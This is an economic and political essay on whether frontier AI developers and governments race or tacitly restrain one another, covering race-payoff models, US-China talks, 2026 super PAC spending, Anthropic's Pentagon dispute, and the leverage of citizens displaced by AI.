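These figures measure Anthropic's speed, not its distance from its rivals. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The drop could mean Anthropic is pulling away, but METR suggests two other explanations: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

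Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. If Anthropic is right, rivals could copy at least part of what it has learned, and its lead depends partly on secrecy.

Outsiders also learn late about models that developers haven't released. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, almost four months later. In that time, a developer moving at twice its rivals' speed would add about four months of progress to its lead.

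Even a growing lead would be decisive only if its holder could turn it into wealth, weapons or political control before others caught up, and a country with nuclear weapons could still threaten to use them. Nobody knows how large a lead this would take. The short leads of recent years suggest that any one developer's chance of success is low, but that chance would rise if one company accelerated and kept its methods secret.

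### Could the United States and China hold back?

The United States and China meet several of the conditions for tacit restraint. They are the two main competitors, and both expect to deal with each other for decades. They also trade chips, minerals and other goods, so either could use trade to retaliate for a defection in AI. But their leaders may give less weight to the long term, especially a president with only a few years left in office.

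Verification is much harder. Satellites can spot a new data center but can't show what it is computing. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so an inspector who only counted chips would have missed it. Even with the company's cooperation, METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. A foreign inspector would probably see far less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder as models improve.

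The countries would also have to agree on where to stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a joint slowdown can begin with the leader holding back while the follower races to catch up, after which both keep to a safe speed. An American president would struggle to explain to voters why the country was letting China catch up. Freezing both countries at their current positions would avoid that problem, but China would have to accept second place.

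President Trump and President Xi took a small step in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue" in the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

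CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The incident channel could help one government convince the other that an AI agent's break-in was an accident and not an attack. But neither government announced limits on what it would build or a way to check on the other.

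### Export controls as punishment

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. China also has leverage. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, then suspended them after Trump and Xi met.

Such measures deter a race only if they depend on what the other country does. Suppose export controls would reduce what a country has left after a failed race from 5 to 3. If its rival imposes them only after a defection, the prize needed to justify racing rises from 55 to 73. If the rival imposes them regardless, the country also earns less by holding back, say 8 instead of 10, and the prize needed is only 53, slightly less than with no controls.

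Washington introduced its chip controls mainly to slow China's military and AI development, not to punish China for breaking an understanding, so they resemble a move in the race. They may still reduce China's chance of winning, which would make racing less attractive to it. But export controls work slowly, because a country can use the chips it already has or buy more through intermediaries. They also give the country a reason to build its own chip industry, which weakens the threat of future controls.

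### Stopping a bid before it succeeds

Punishing a rival is no use once it has won a decisive lead, so the others have to threaten to act before then. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can already make such a threat. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack data centers physically. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

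In the example above, suppose rivals would stop four out of five bids that would otherwise succeed. The chance of success then falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the prize needed to justify racing rises from 55 to 255.

Critics doubt that rivals would recognize a bid for a decisive lead in time to stop it. A decisive advance in AI could come from a better algorithm running in an ordinary data center, which would be harder to detect than a missile launch. A government that expected sabotage could also spread its computers over many sites or put them underground. Since nobody knows which advance would prove decisive, a rival might strike too late or attack a harmless project.

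A mistaken attack could do lasting damage. The firms in Green and Porter's model fight price wars even though none of them has cheated, and then go back to cooperating. Two nuclear powers might not be able to resume cooperation after one had bombed the other's data centers. For the same reason, the threat of a physical attack may not be believable.

Covert sabotage is more plausible because states have used it before. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program around 2010 without starting a war. It delayed the program but did not end it. A delay might be enough to prevent a decisive lead in AI if rivals were only a few months behind, but they would have to keep finding new ways into the leader's systems.

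### Governments and their own developers

A government can enforce a slowdown among its developers more reliably than they can themselves, because it can inspect training runs, fine cheats and withhold licenses or chips. In the running example, a fine that left a failed defector with 1 instead of 5 would raise the threshold from 55 to 91. A successful defector would also owe the fine, unless its lead was large enough for it to ignore the law.

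A government can also end restraint by demanding speed. If it promised enough contracts and subsidies to leave a firm that raced and failed with 8, the threshold would fall to 28. Bessent argued that America could not pause because China would not, which is a reason to make such promises. If the government ordered the work in secret, other developers might discover that a rival had sped up but not know whether it was defecting or following orders, and they would have reason to speed up in either case.

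An understanding between the United States and China would depend on each government's control over its own AI companies, because China would judge American restraint by the fastest American developer. The Chinese government has more direct power over its companies. An American president faces more limits from courts and Congress, but a slowdown written into law would be harder for the next president to abandon, so China might have more reason to trust it.

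### What if everyone expects a race to end in disaster?

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this as a sign that each firm would rather slow down if its rivals did too.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to leave should go after the hare.

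Suppose two rivals each get 10 if both hold back, while the winner of a race gets all 20. If only one races, it wins unless there is a disaster. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning. The loser gets nothing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing.

| Risk of disaster in a race | Choice | Value if the rival holds back | Value if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 10 | 0 |
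| 10% | Race | 18 | 9 |
| 60% | Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | Race | 8 | 4 |

At a 10 percent risk of disaster, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both would be better off if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat of retaliation cannot solve it because the loser cannot retaliate once the other side has won. At a 60 percent risk, holding back is best if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At a 90 percent risk, that likelihood only has to exceed about 11 percent.

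A larger prize makes a stag hunt less likely. If the winner would gain 20, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk of disaster exceeds 50 percent. If the winner would gain 100, the risk has to exceed 90 percent.

Some researchers think states have good reason to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases a state's own risks and makes its opponents more likely to race, and that the state may be overestimating the benefits. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

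*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view, that rivals will race however large the catastrophe. The right-hand column of the table shows how this could happen. An actor that expects its rival to race faces the disaster whether or not it races too, so it does better by trying to win. A worse disaster could change an actor's choice only if it thinks its rival might hold back.

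*Racing to Ruin* examines when rivals would trust each other enough to stop racing. If two rational firms see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and follow. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, both may race forever. They may also race forever if each suspects that the other is a fanatic who would never stop, and a strong enough suspicion makes disaster certain. Faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

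For restraint to hold, both sides also have to believe in the danger. If one government puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent and the other puts it at 60 percent, the first will race whatever the other does. The second, knowing this, can expect a payoff of 0 if it holds back and 4 if it races.

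## Do AI companies compete for the favor of regulators and the public?

AI companies all need things that only officials and voters can give them, such as permits for data centers, government contracts and laws they find acceptable. In 2026 some of them backed opposing sides in elections and quarreled in public, but their proposals for regulating AI became more similar.

A company competes for favor if it offers voters or officials better terms than its rivals, for example by accepting stricter audits, or if it exposes a rival's faults. Companies that were tacitly colluding would lobby for the same laws and keep quiet about each other's failings. Neither pattern is conclusive, because companies that honestly agree about a danger will also ask for similar laws, and rivals can trade insults without changing anything they sell. The evidence is stronger when a company gives up money to take a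 different position and its rivals then either join it or take its place.

### Why an industry may want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few large firms each have a lot to gain from a favorable rule, while each consumer loses too little to fight it. Stigler expected established firms to prefer limits on entry to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money. He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railroads faced less competition from trucks because they carried freight over long distances.

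Critics of AI regulation call this regulatory capture, where rules written to protect the public end up protecting established companies. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The rule has to raise the price the firm can charge for the same quantity by more than it raises the firm's cost per unit.

The earlier example of a competitive fringe shows when this happens. The leaders act as one and produce each unit at a cost of 10. At price P, buyers want 100 − P units and smaller suppliers offer 3(P − 20). Suppose a testing requirement adds 2 to the leaders' unit cost.

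| Rule | Price above which small suppliers sell | Market price | Leaders' sales | Leaders' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 20 | 25 | 60 | 900 |
| Testing adds 2 to everyone's cost | 22 | 26.75 | 59 | 870 |
| Testing adds 8 to small suppliers' costs | 28 | 29 | 68 | 1,156 |
| Small suppliers are exempt | 20 | 26 | 56 | 784 |

The leaders gain from the rule only if testing costs small suppliers much more than it costs the leaders, and only because the leaders already hold their price above cost. If they competed the price down to their own cost, they would earn nothing with or without the rule. A costly rule is therefore worth more to companies that have stopped undercutting one another.

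### Opposing money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. By April the network had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

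Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated nonprofit in February and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, but that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million to Public First. By late June, the side calling for safeguards had spent nearly $28 million and the other side $22 million, according to Transformer figures cited by Fortune (2026).

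Much of this money went into one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, but the defeat may still have discouraged other legislators from pushing state AI rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who do so as one of the donors' aims.

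Neither network did much to win voters over to its view of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad recommended a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". With ads like these, the networks compete more for the gratitude of future lawmakers than for the public's approval.

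Both networks then retreated. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by Sledge's count. Their largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future in support of Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

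Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). In the autumn he told OpenAI's staff that he did not plan to pay the second half. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from employees. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

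Poor results and hostile voters are enough to explain this retreat. A truce would look much the same, though, because rivals whose spending cancels out would both be better off spending less. If the two networks had reached an understanding, they would probably also stay out of each other's races in 2028, even where one had a good chance of winning.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats the donors as a single group that gave more than $180 million in total, which obscures how much of the money the two sides spent against each other. But the Center reasonably argues that a handful of donors defined the choice between the two sides, and that ordinary voters could not match either side's spending.

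### Anthropic's refusal and its rivals' response

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of rivalry than the elections because the company had much more at stake. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In late February 2026 the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well as the military.

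If Anthropic's rivals had also refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept limits or do without the best American models. But xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, and within hours of the announcement against Anthropic, OpenAI said it had its own agreement to supply classified systems. Altman had said that week that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, and he said the new contract preserved them. He later conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic.

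OpenAI broke no settled restraint, so its deal was a defection only in a loose sense. OpenAI took business from a rival that officials were punishing, which is ordinary competition for the government's favor. Anthropic's stand won it some favor with the public. The next day, Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. The chart reflects only a few days of downloads, but it suggests that some customers notice and reward a company that breaks from the others.

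The punishment has lasted longer than the reward. On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, although a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

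Any developer that insisted on limits could face the same treatment, because every developer can influence its own models. The others therefore have a reason to avoid similar disputes, even if they agree with Anthropic. Officials can reward or punish one company at a time, while members of the public mostly act separately, so a company that has to choose between them may well choose the officials.

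Anthropic's position was not a blanket refusal to build weapons. Amodei said in a CBS interview in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, called for making such weapons accountable to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers.

### Attacks in public

AI companies also criticize each other directly. In February 2026, after OpenAI had announced plans to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked the idea and promised to keep Claude free of them. Altman called the commercials dishonest. Anthropic was competing on something that matters to users, since it gave up a source of revenue to make the promise. The promise cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

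In November, people at several AI companies disagreed about whether humans should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

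Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He opposed letting AI govern, but distinguished this from letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug. He also accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

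Amodei's complaint provides a reasonable standard for judging such disputes. If Meta or OpenAI had promised to keep a person in charge of decisions that Claude makes alone, customers would have had a real choice. The argument did not change the fact that all of these companies sell agents that do long tasks with little supervision, but it does show that the companies have no understanding to protect each other's reputations.

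### Growing agreement on regulation

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis each published detailed views on regulation within five weeks in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found in July that they agreed on a rough framework. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a body that could set standards and limit access to dangerous systems. They also wanted the United States to set the terms, instead of a patchwork of states or rival countries. Altman and Elon Musk both praised Hassabis's proposal.

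They disagreed about who should have the last word:

- **Amodei** wanted a federal agency that could block a release immediately, like the regulator that certifies aircraft.
- **Hassabis** wanted a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees. It would begin with voluntary reviews.
- **Altman** wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that certifies countries and companies.

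Stigler's work on oligopoly predicts this kind of agreement, since he thought rivals could agree on favorable legislation more easily than on most other policies. But the three men had a more immediate reason to agree. The US government had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, and companies in that position may all prefer predictable restrictions to improvised ones.

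On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. None of the signatories can now easily win favor by being the first to offer these terms, though any of them could still offer more.

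The companies' positions on state laws have also moved closer together. Anthropic supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the nonprofit it funds opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. The nonprofit could therefore accept strong federal rules in place of state ones. Leading the Future also wants a national framework, so the two sides differ mainly over how strict it should be.

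In October Anthropic seemed to be asking for less in return. Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

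The bill was also weaker than Amodei's June proposal, which called for the government to authorize and inspect any private organizations that tested models. Evaluators under the October bill would have needed no license. Anthropic may have wanted a bill that Congress could pass, but a bill that is easier on all frontier developers is still closer to a common industry position than the June proposal was. The advocates' reaction led Anthropic to promise changes, so it still had something to lose by disappointing them.

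### Does unpopularity reward a company that breaks ranks?

Americans are wary of AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said it was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73 percent somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent opposed building AI data centers near them.

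A company that sides with so large a majority by warning about its competitors' AI can also hurt itself. Suppose a developer has 25 of a market's 100 customers and runs a campaign about the dangers of its rivals' products. It wins 4 of their customers, but the campaign also scares away 8 percent of every company's customers. The developer ends up with about 27 customers and its rivals with about 65. If it had started with 50, the same campaign would have left it with slightly fewer than 50, because a larger company loses more customers when people turn against the whole industry.

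Some in the industry object to Amodei's warnings for this reason. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, blames him for adding to the hostility that makes data centers hard to build. Amodei replied that the public's distrust has deeper causes and that the industry can't fix it with "a glitzy marketing campaign". In his view, AI companies have to deliver the benefits they promised, such as cures for cancer.

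The polls asked about AI in general, not about particular developers, so they don't show whether the public would reward a company that dissented. So far, politicians and local campaigners have most clearly benefited from AI's unpopularity. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, which hurts careful and careless developers alike. Unpopularity can also lead rivals to cooperate, as with the September accord, which was partly a joint attempt to calm the public. The public can favor one company only if it can tell that company apart from the others, as it could when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

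### Is the safety advocacy sincere?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that only it can easily meet. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes an August exchange between Sacks and Amodei that began with comments Baker made on a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Amodei responded on X that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that he wanted to leave room for open-weight models. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models.

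Sacks then compared Amodei's proposed regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state driver's license offices known for long lines. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China pressed ahead. "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", he wrote; "we believe it is too powerful to centralize." Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, though large chains probably find it easier to comply.

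If the exemptions work, Anthropic's proposals resemble the last row of the table, in which the leaders lose profit. That is evidence against Sacks's charge. But Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, which raise costs for the Chinese developers who supply much of the competitive fringe. These controls help Anthropic commercially, whatever their effect on national security.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of opposite faults. Sacks thinks its rules would be too burdensome for small companies, while the safety advocates who read the October bill thought it was too lenient on large ones. A law could have both faults if it required a lot of expensive testing but gave the government little power to act on the results.

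Amodei can believe every warning he gives and still profit from the laws he proposes. The Pentagon dispute suggests that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for its principles, but that does not prove that its position on another issue is disinterested. How the exemptions are drafted matters more for competition than the motive behind them. If a law applied to every model above a fixed level of ability, open models would reach that level within months of the leading models, and their developers would face the same testing with far less money. A threshold based on revenue, or one that rose as the leading models improved, would exempt small suppliers for longer, but it would also leave more models untested as they became dangerous.

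## Would economically idle citizens still be worth competing for?

Rivalry among AI companies and governments can help people only while people have something the rivals want. If AI took over most paid work, the rivals might stop competing for the public even without colluding.

### Two ways competition can fail

Suppose each citizen's support is worth $30,000 a year to each of two rivals. If one offers citizens $10,000 a year, the other can offer $11,000 and still gain $19,000 per citizen. The bidding continues until the offers are close to $30,000. If the rivals instead collude tacitly at $3,000, each wins half the citizens and gains $13,500 per citizen, averaged over all the citizens. Either could win everyone by offering slightly more, but the other would soon match the offer.

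Now suppose AI does the citizens' work, and their support is worth only 2. Neither rival will offer more than 2, however fiercely they compete, because a rival that won with a higher offer would lose money.

| What the citizens' support is worth | Offer under competition | Offer under collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Close to 30 | 3 |
| 2 | Close to 2 | 0.2 |

Ending the collusion would bring each citizen almost 27 if their support is worth 30, but less than 2 if it is worth 2. An outsider who sees an offer of 2 or 3 can't tell from its size whether the rivals are colluding or the support is worth little. To tell, the outsider would need to know whether either rival would profit by offering more.

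If citizens become less valuable to the firms and states that compete for them, the gain from outbidding a rival and the profit from colluding shrink in the same proportion, so the change does not by itself make collusion easier.

The fall from 30 to 2 is a forecast, and employment figures don't yet show anything like it. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

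### What people could still offer

People without jobs could still spend money if they received transfers or owned assets, and companies that sell to the public need that spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy and labor income about 60 percent, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, so most of what people now spend comes from work.

Spending funded by government transfers protects people less than it seems to. Suppose a government taxes AI companies $100 and gives the money to citizens, who spend all of it on products that cost those same companies $60 to make. The companies compete for customers because each wants as much of the $100 as it can get. But as a group they have paid $100 in tax and earned back only $40, so they would all be better off if the government ended both the tax and the payments. Income from assets that citizens own doesn't depend on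 the government renewing it each year, although it does depend on courts enforcing property rights.

The economy might also need ordinary consumers less. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to trade land, energy, computing power and robots with one another and with the very rich, who will have projects of their own. A café chain would go out of business in such an economy, while a power company could do better than ever.

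Elected politicians need votes, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. But AI could make votes easier to win by making persuasion more effective than concessions. Votes could also matter less if politicians come to rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws, because electing different politicians would then change little.

Governments also need cooperation. They depend on most people paying taxes and obeying the law without being forced to, and on soldiers and police who could refuse an order. A government that mistreats the groups it recruits from may lose its army. It would have less to fear if machines did the policing and a few AI companies paid most of the tax. Amodei has proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, which would keep the government partly dependent on people willing to carry out its orders. AI companies need cooperation too,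 at least while voters can block their data centers.

Advertisers pay for attention because viewers buy things, so attention would lose much of its commercial value if viewers had no money. It would still be valuable to anyone seeking votes. Developers already depend less on user data than they once did. Data about what people want is useful mainly to someone who expects to gain from satisfying those wants.

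Finally, people without jobs can't gain leverage by striking, but they can still block roads, sabotage equipment or overthrow a government. Rulers may pay a great deal to prevent that. AI could reduce how much they need to pay by identifying organizers early and supplying weapons that don't require a loyal army.

### Why some rulers serve the public

Many rulers have stayed in power for decades while neglecting most of their people, and selectorate theory explains how. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) defines the selectorate as everyone with a real say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The coalition might be half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship.

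A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as money and contracts, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. A leader who has $100 million to spend and needs 1,000 supporters can give each $100,000. If the leader needs 10 million supporters, each would get only $10, and building hospitals would please them more.

Let W be the size of the coalition and p the cost of one unit of public goods, where a unit of private goods for one person costs 1. Under the preferences that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume, a challenger should offer to spend a share W/(W + p) of the budget on public goods if those goods bring in no revenue. With p at 10,000, the share is 9 percent for a coalition of 1,000, half for a coalition of 10,000, and 99 percent for a coalition of 1 million.

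Supporters in a small coalition also stay loyal for little reward. Suppose a dictator's coalition has 1,000 places and a million people are eligible. A supporter who helps a challenger take over has only a one in 1,000 chance of a lasting place in the new coalition, so few will take the risk. Rivals for power in such a country can compete fiercely for insiders' support without offering the public anything.

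In the theory, citizens' work matters because it affects the government's budget. Healthy and educated people produce more, and the government taxes what they produce. If every $100 spent on public goods brings back $40 in taxes, the net cost is $60. Once AI does the work, the spending no longer brings back those taxes, so the net cost rises to the full $100.

With the same preferences, and with the government's other income unchanged, a challenger would then offer 62 percent less in public goods to a coalition of 1,000 and 40 percent less to a coalition of 1 million. But the government would probably also collect revenue from AI. If that doubled its other income, public goods would end up 24 percent lower than before in the country with the small coalition and 20 percent higher in the country with the large one. On this theory, people who lose their jobs but keep an effective vote could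 be better off.

A leader with plenty of unearned income has more reason to take that vote away. A free press and the right to assemble make a country more productive, but they also help people organize a revolt. Suppressing these freedoms reduces tax revenue, so a leader who relies on oil or foreign aid instead of taxes loses little by doing it.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this with data from 108 countries between 1972 and 1994, looking at periods when protests, riots, strikes and similar threats had been increasing. In countries with the smallest coalitions, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10 percent of national income was followed five years later by a fall in public goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The extra revenue or aid made no significant difference in countries with the largest coalitions. The test is rough, since its index of public goods includes the number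 of radios and general strikes, and the researchers call their measure of revolutionary threat primitive.

### Do institutions depend on workers?

Selectorate theory takes the size of the coalition at any moment as given. *Gradual Disempowerment* examines what kept governments and markets responsive to so many people. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The paper argues that people may have had even more influence simply because governments, armies and companies could not function without them. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

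On this account, competition alone can remove the reason to look after people, even if nobody seizes power and rivals don't collude. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind a foreign rival.

Redistribution solves only part of the problem. Citizens have some leverage over a government that depends on their taxes, but the leverage shifts to the government when they depend on its payments. Relying on the state to share the gains from AI therefore makes it even more important that the state remain responsive to its people, at a time when it needs them less.

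Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion from the incentives of "powerful actors", such as states and large companies. These actors invest in people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of that incentive once AI earns the money instead. Parents may still prefer human teachers, for example, but a government that no longer expects to tax the pupils later has less reason to pay for schools.

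Drago and Laine cite older cases in which technology changed how many people a ruler needed. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers dominated the battlefield and power became centralized. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, so armies of foot soldiers replaced the charioteers. Power spread out, and economic inequality fell.

These arguments establish an incentive, but countries can respond to the same incentive very differently. They also depend on AI continuing to advance while people lose influence, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out. Mass unemployment might instead bring down governments or stop the construction of data centers before AI had made the unemployed harmless.

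### States that live on oil

In what political scientists call rentier states, the government already gets most of its money from something other than its citizens' work. Drago and Laine use these states as the main precedent for the intelligence curse, and they suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

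Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) had argued that such findings confuse cause and effect. Weak institutions might keep a country from becoming a democracy and also from developing other industries, leaving it dependent on oil. Comparing it with a country that has strong institutions would make oil look responsible for both failures. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found no systematic sign of a resource curse.

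Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries democratized at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries democratized at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 of oil per person a year.

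They attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, the Seven Sisters oil companies kept most of the profit from developing countries' oil. Then governments nationalized the oilfields or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and many rulers could fund their governments with oil revenue for the first time. The timing fits the theory that unearned income frees a government from depending on its citizens. But the timing is not conclusive evidence, because many of the countries that democratized after 1980 were in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and the causes may have been regional.

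Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in another of Haber and Menaldo's arguments. Haber and Menaldo had examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and judged that 45 were no worse off politically, since most had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had become democratic much faster, so oil may still have held back the countries that had it.

The closest AI parallel to the oil industry before the 1970s is a world in which private developers keep most of the profits. A government in that world could not fund itself by taxing its citizens' wages, because they would have none, so it would depend on the developers for revenue. If it taxed the developers heavily or took them over, it would become a rentier state.

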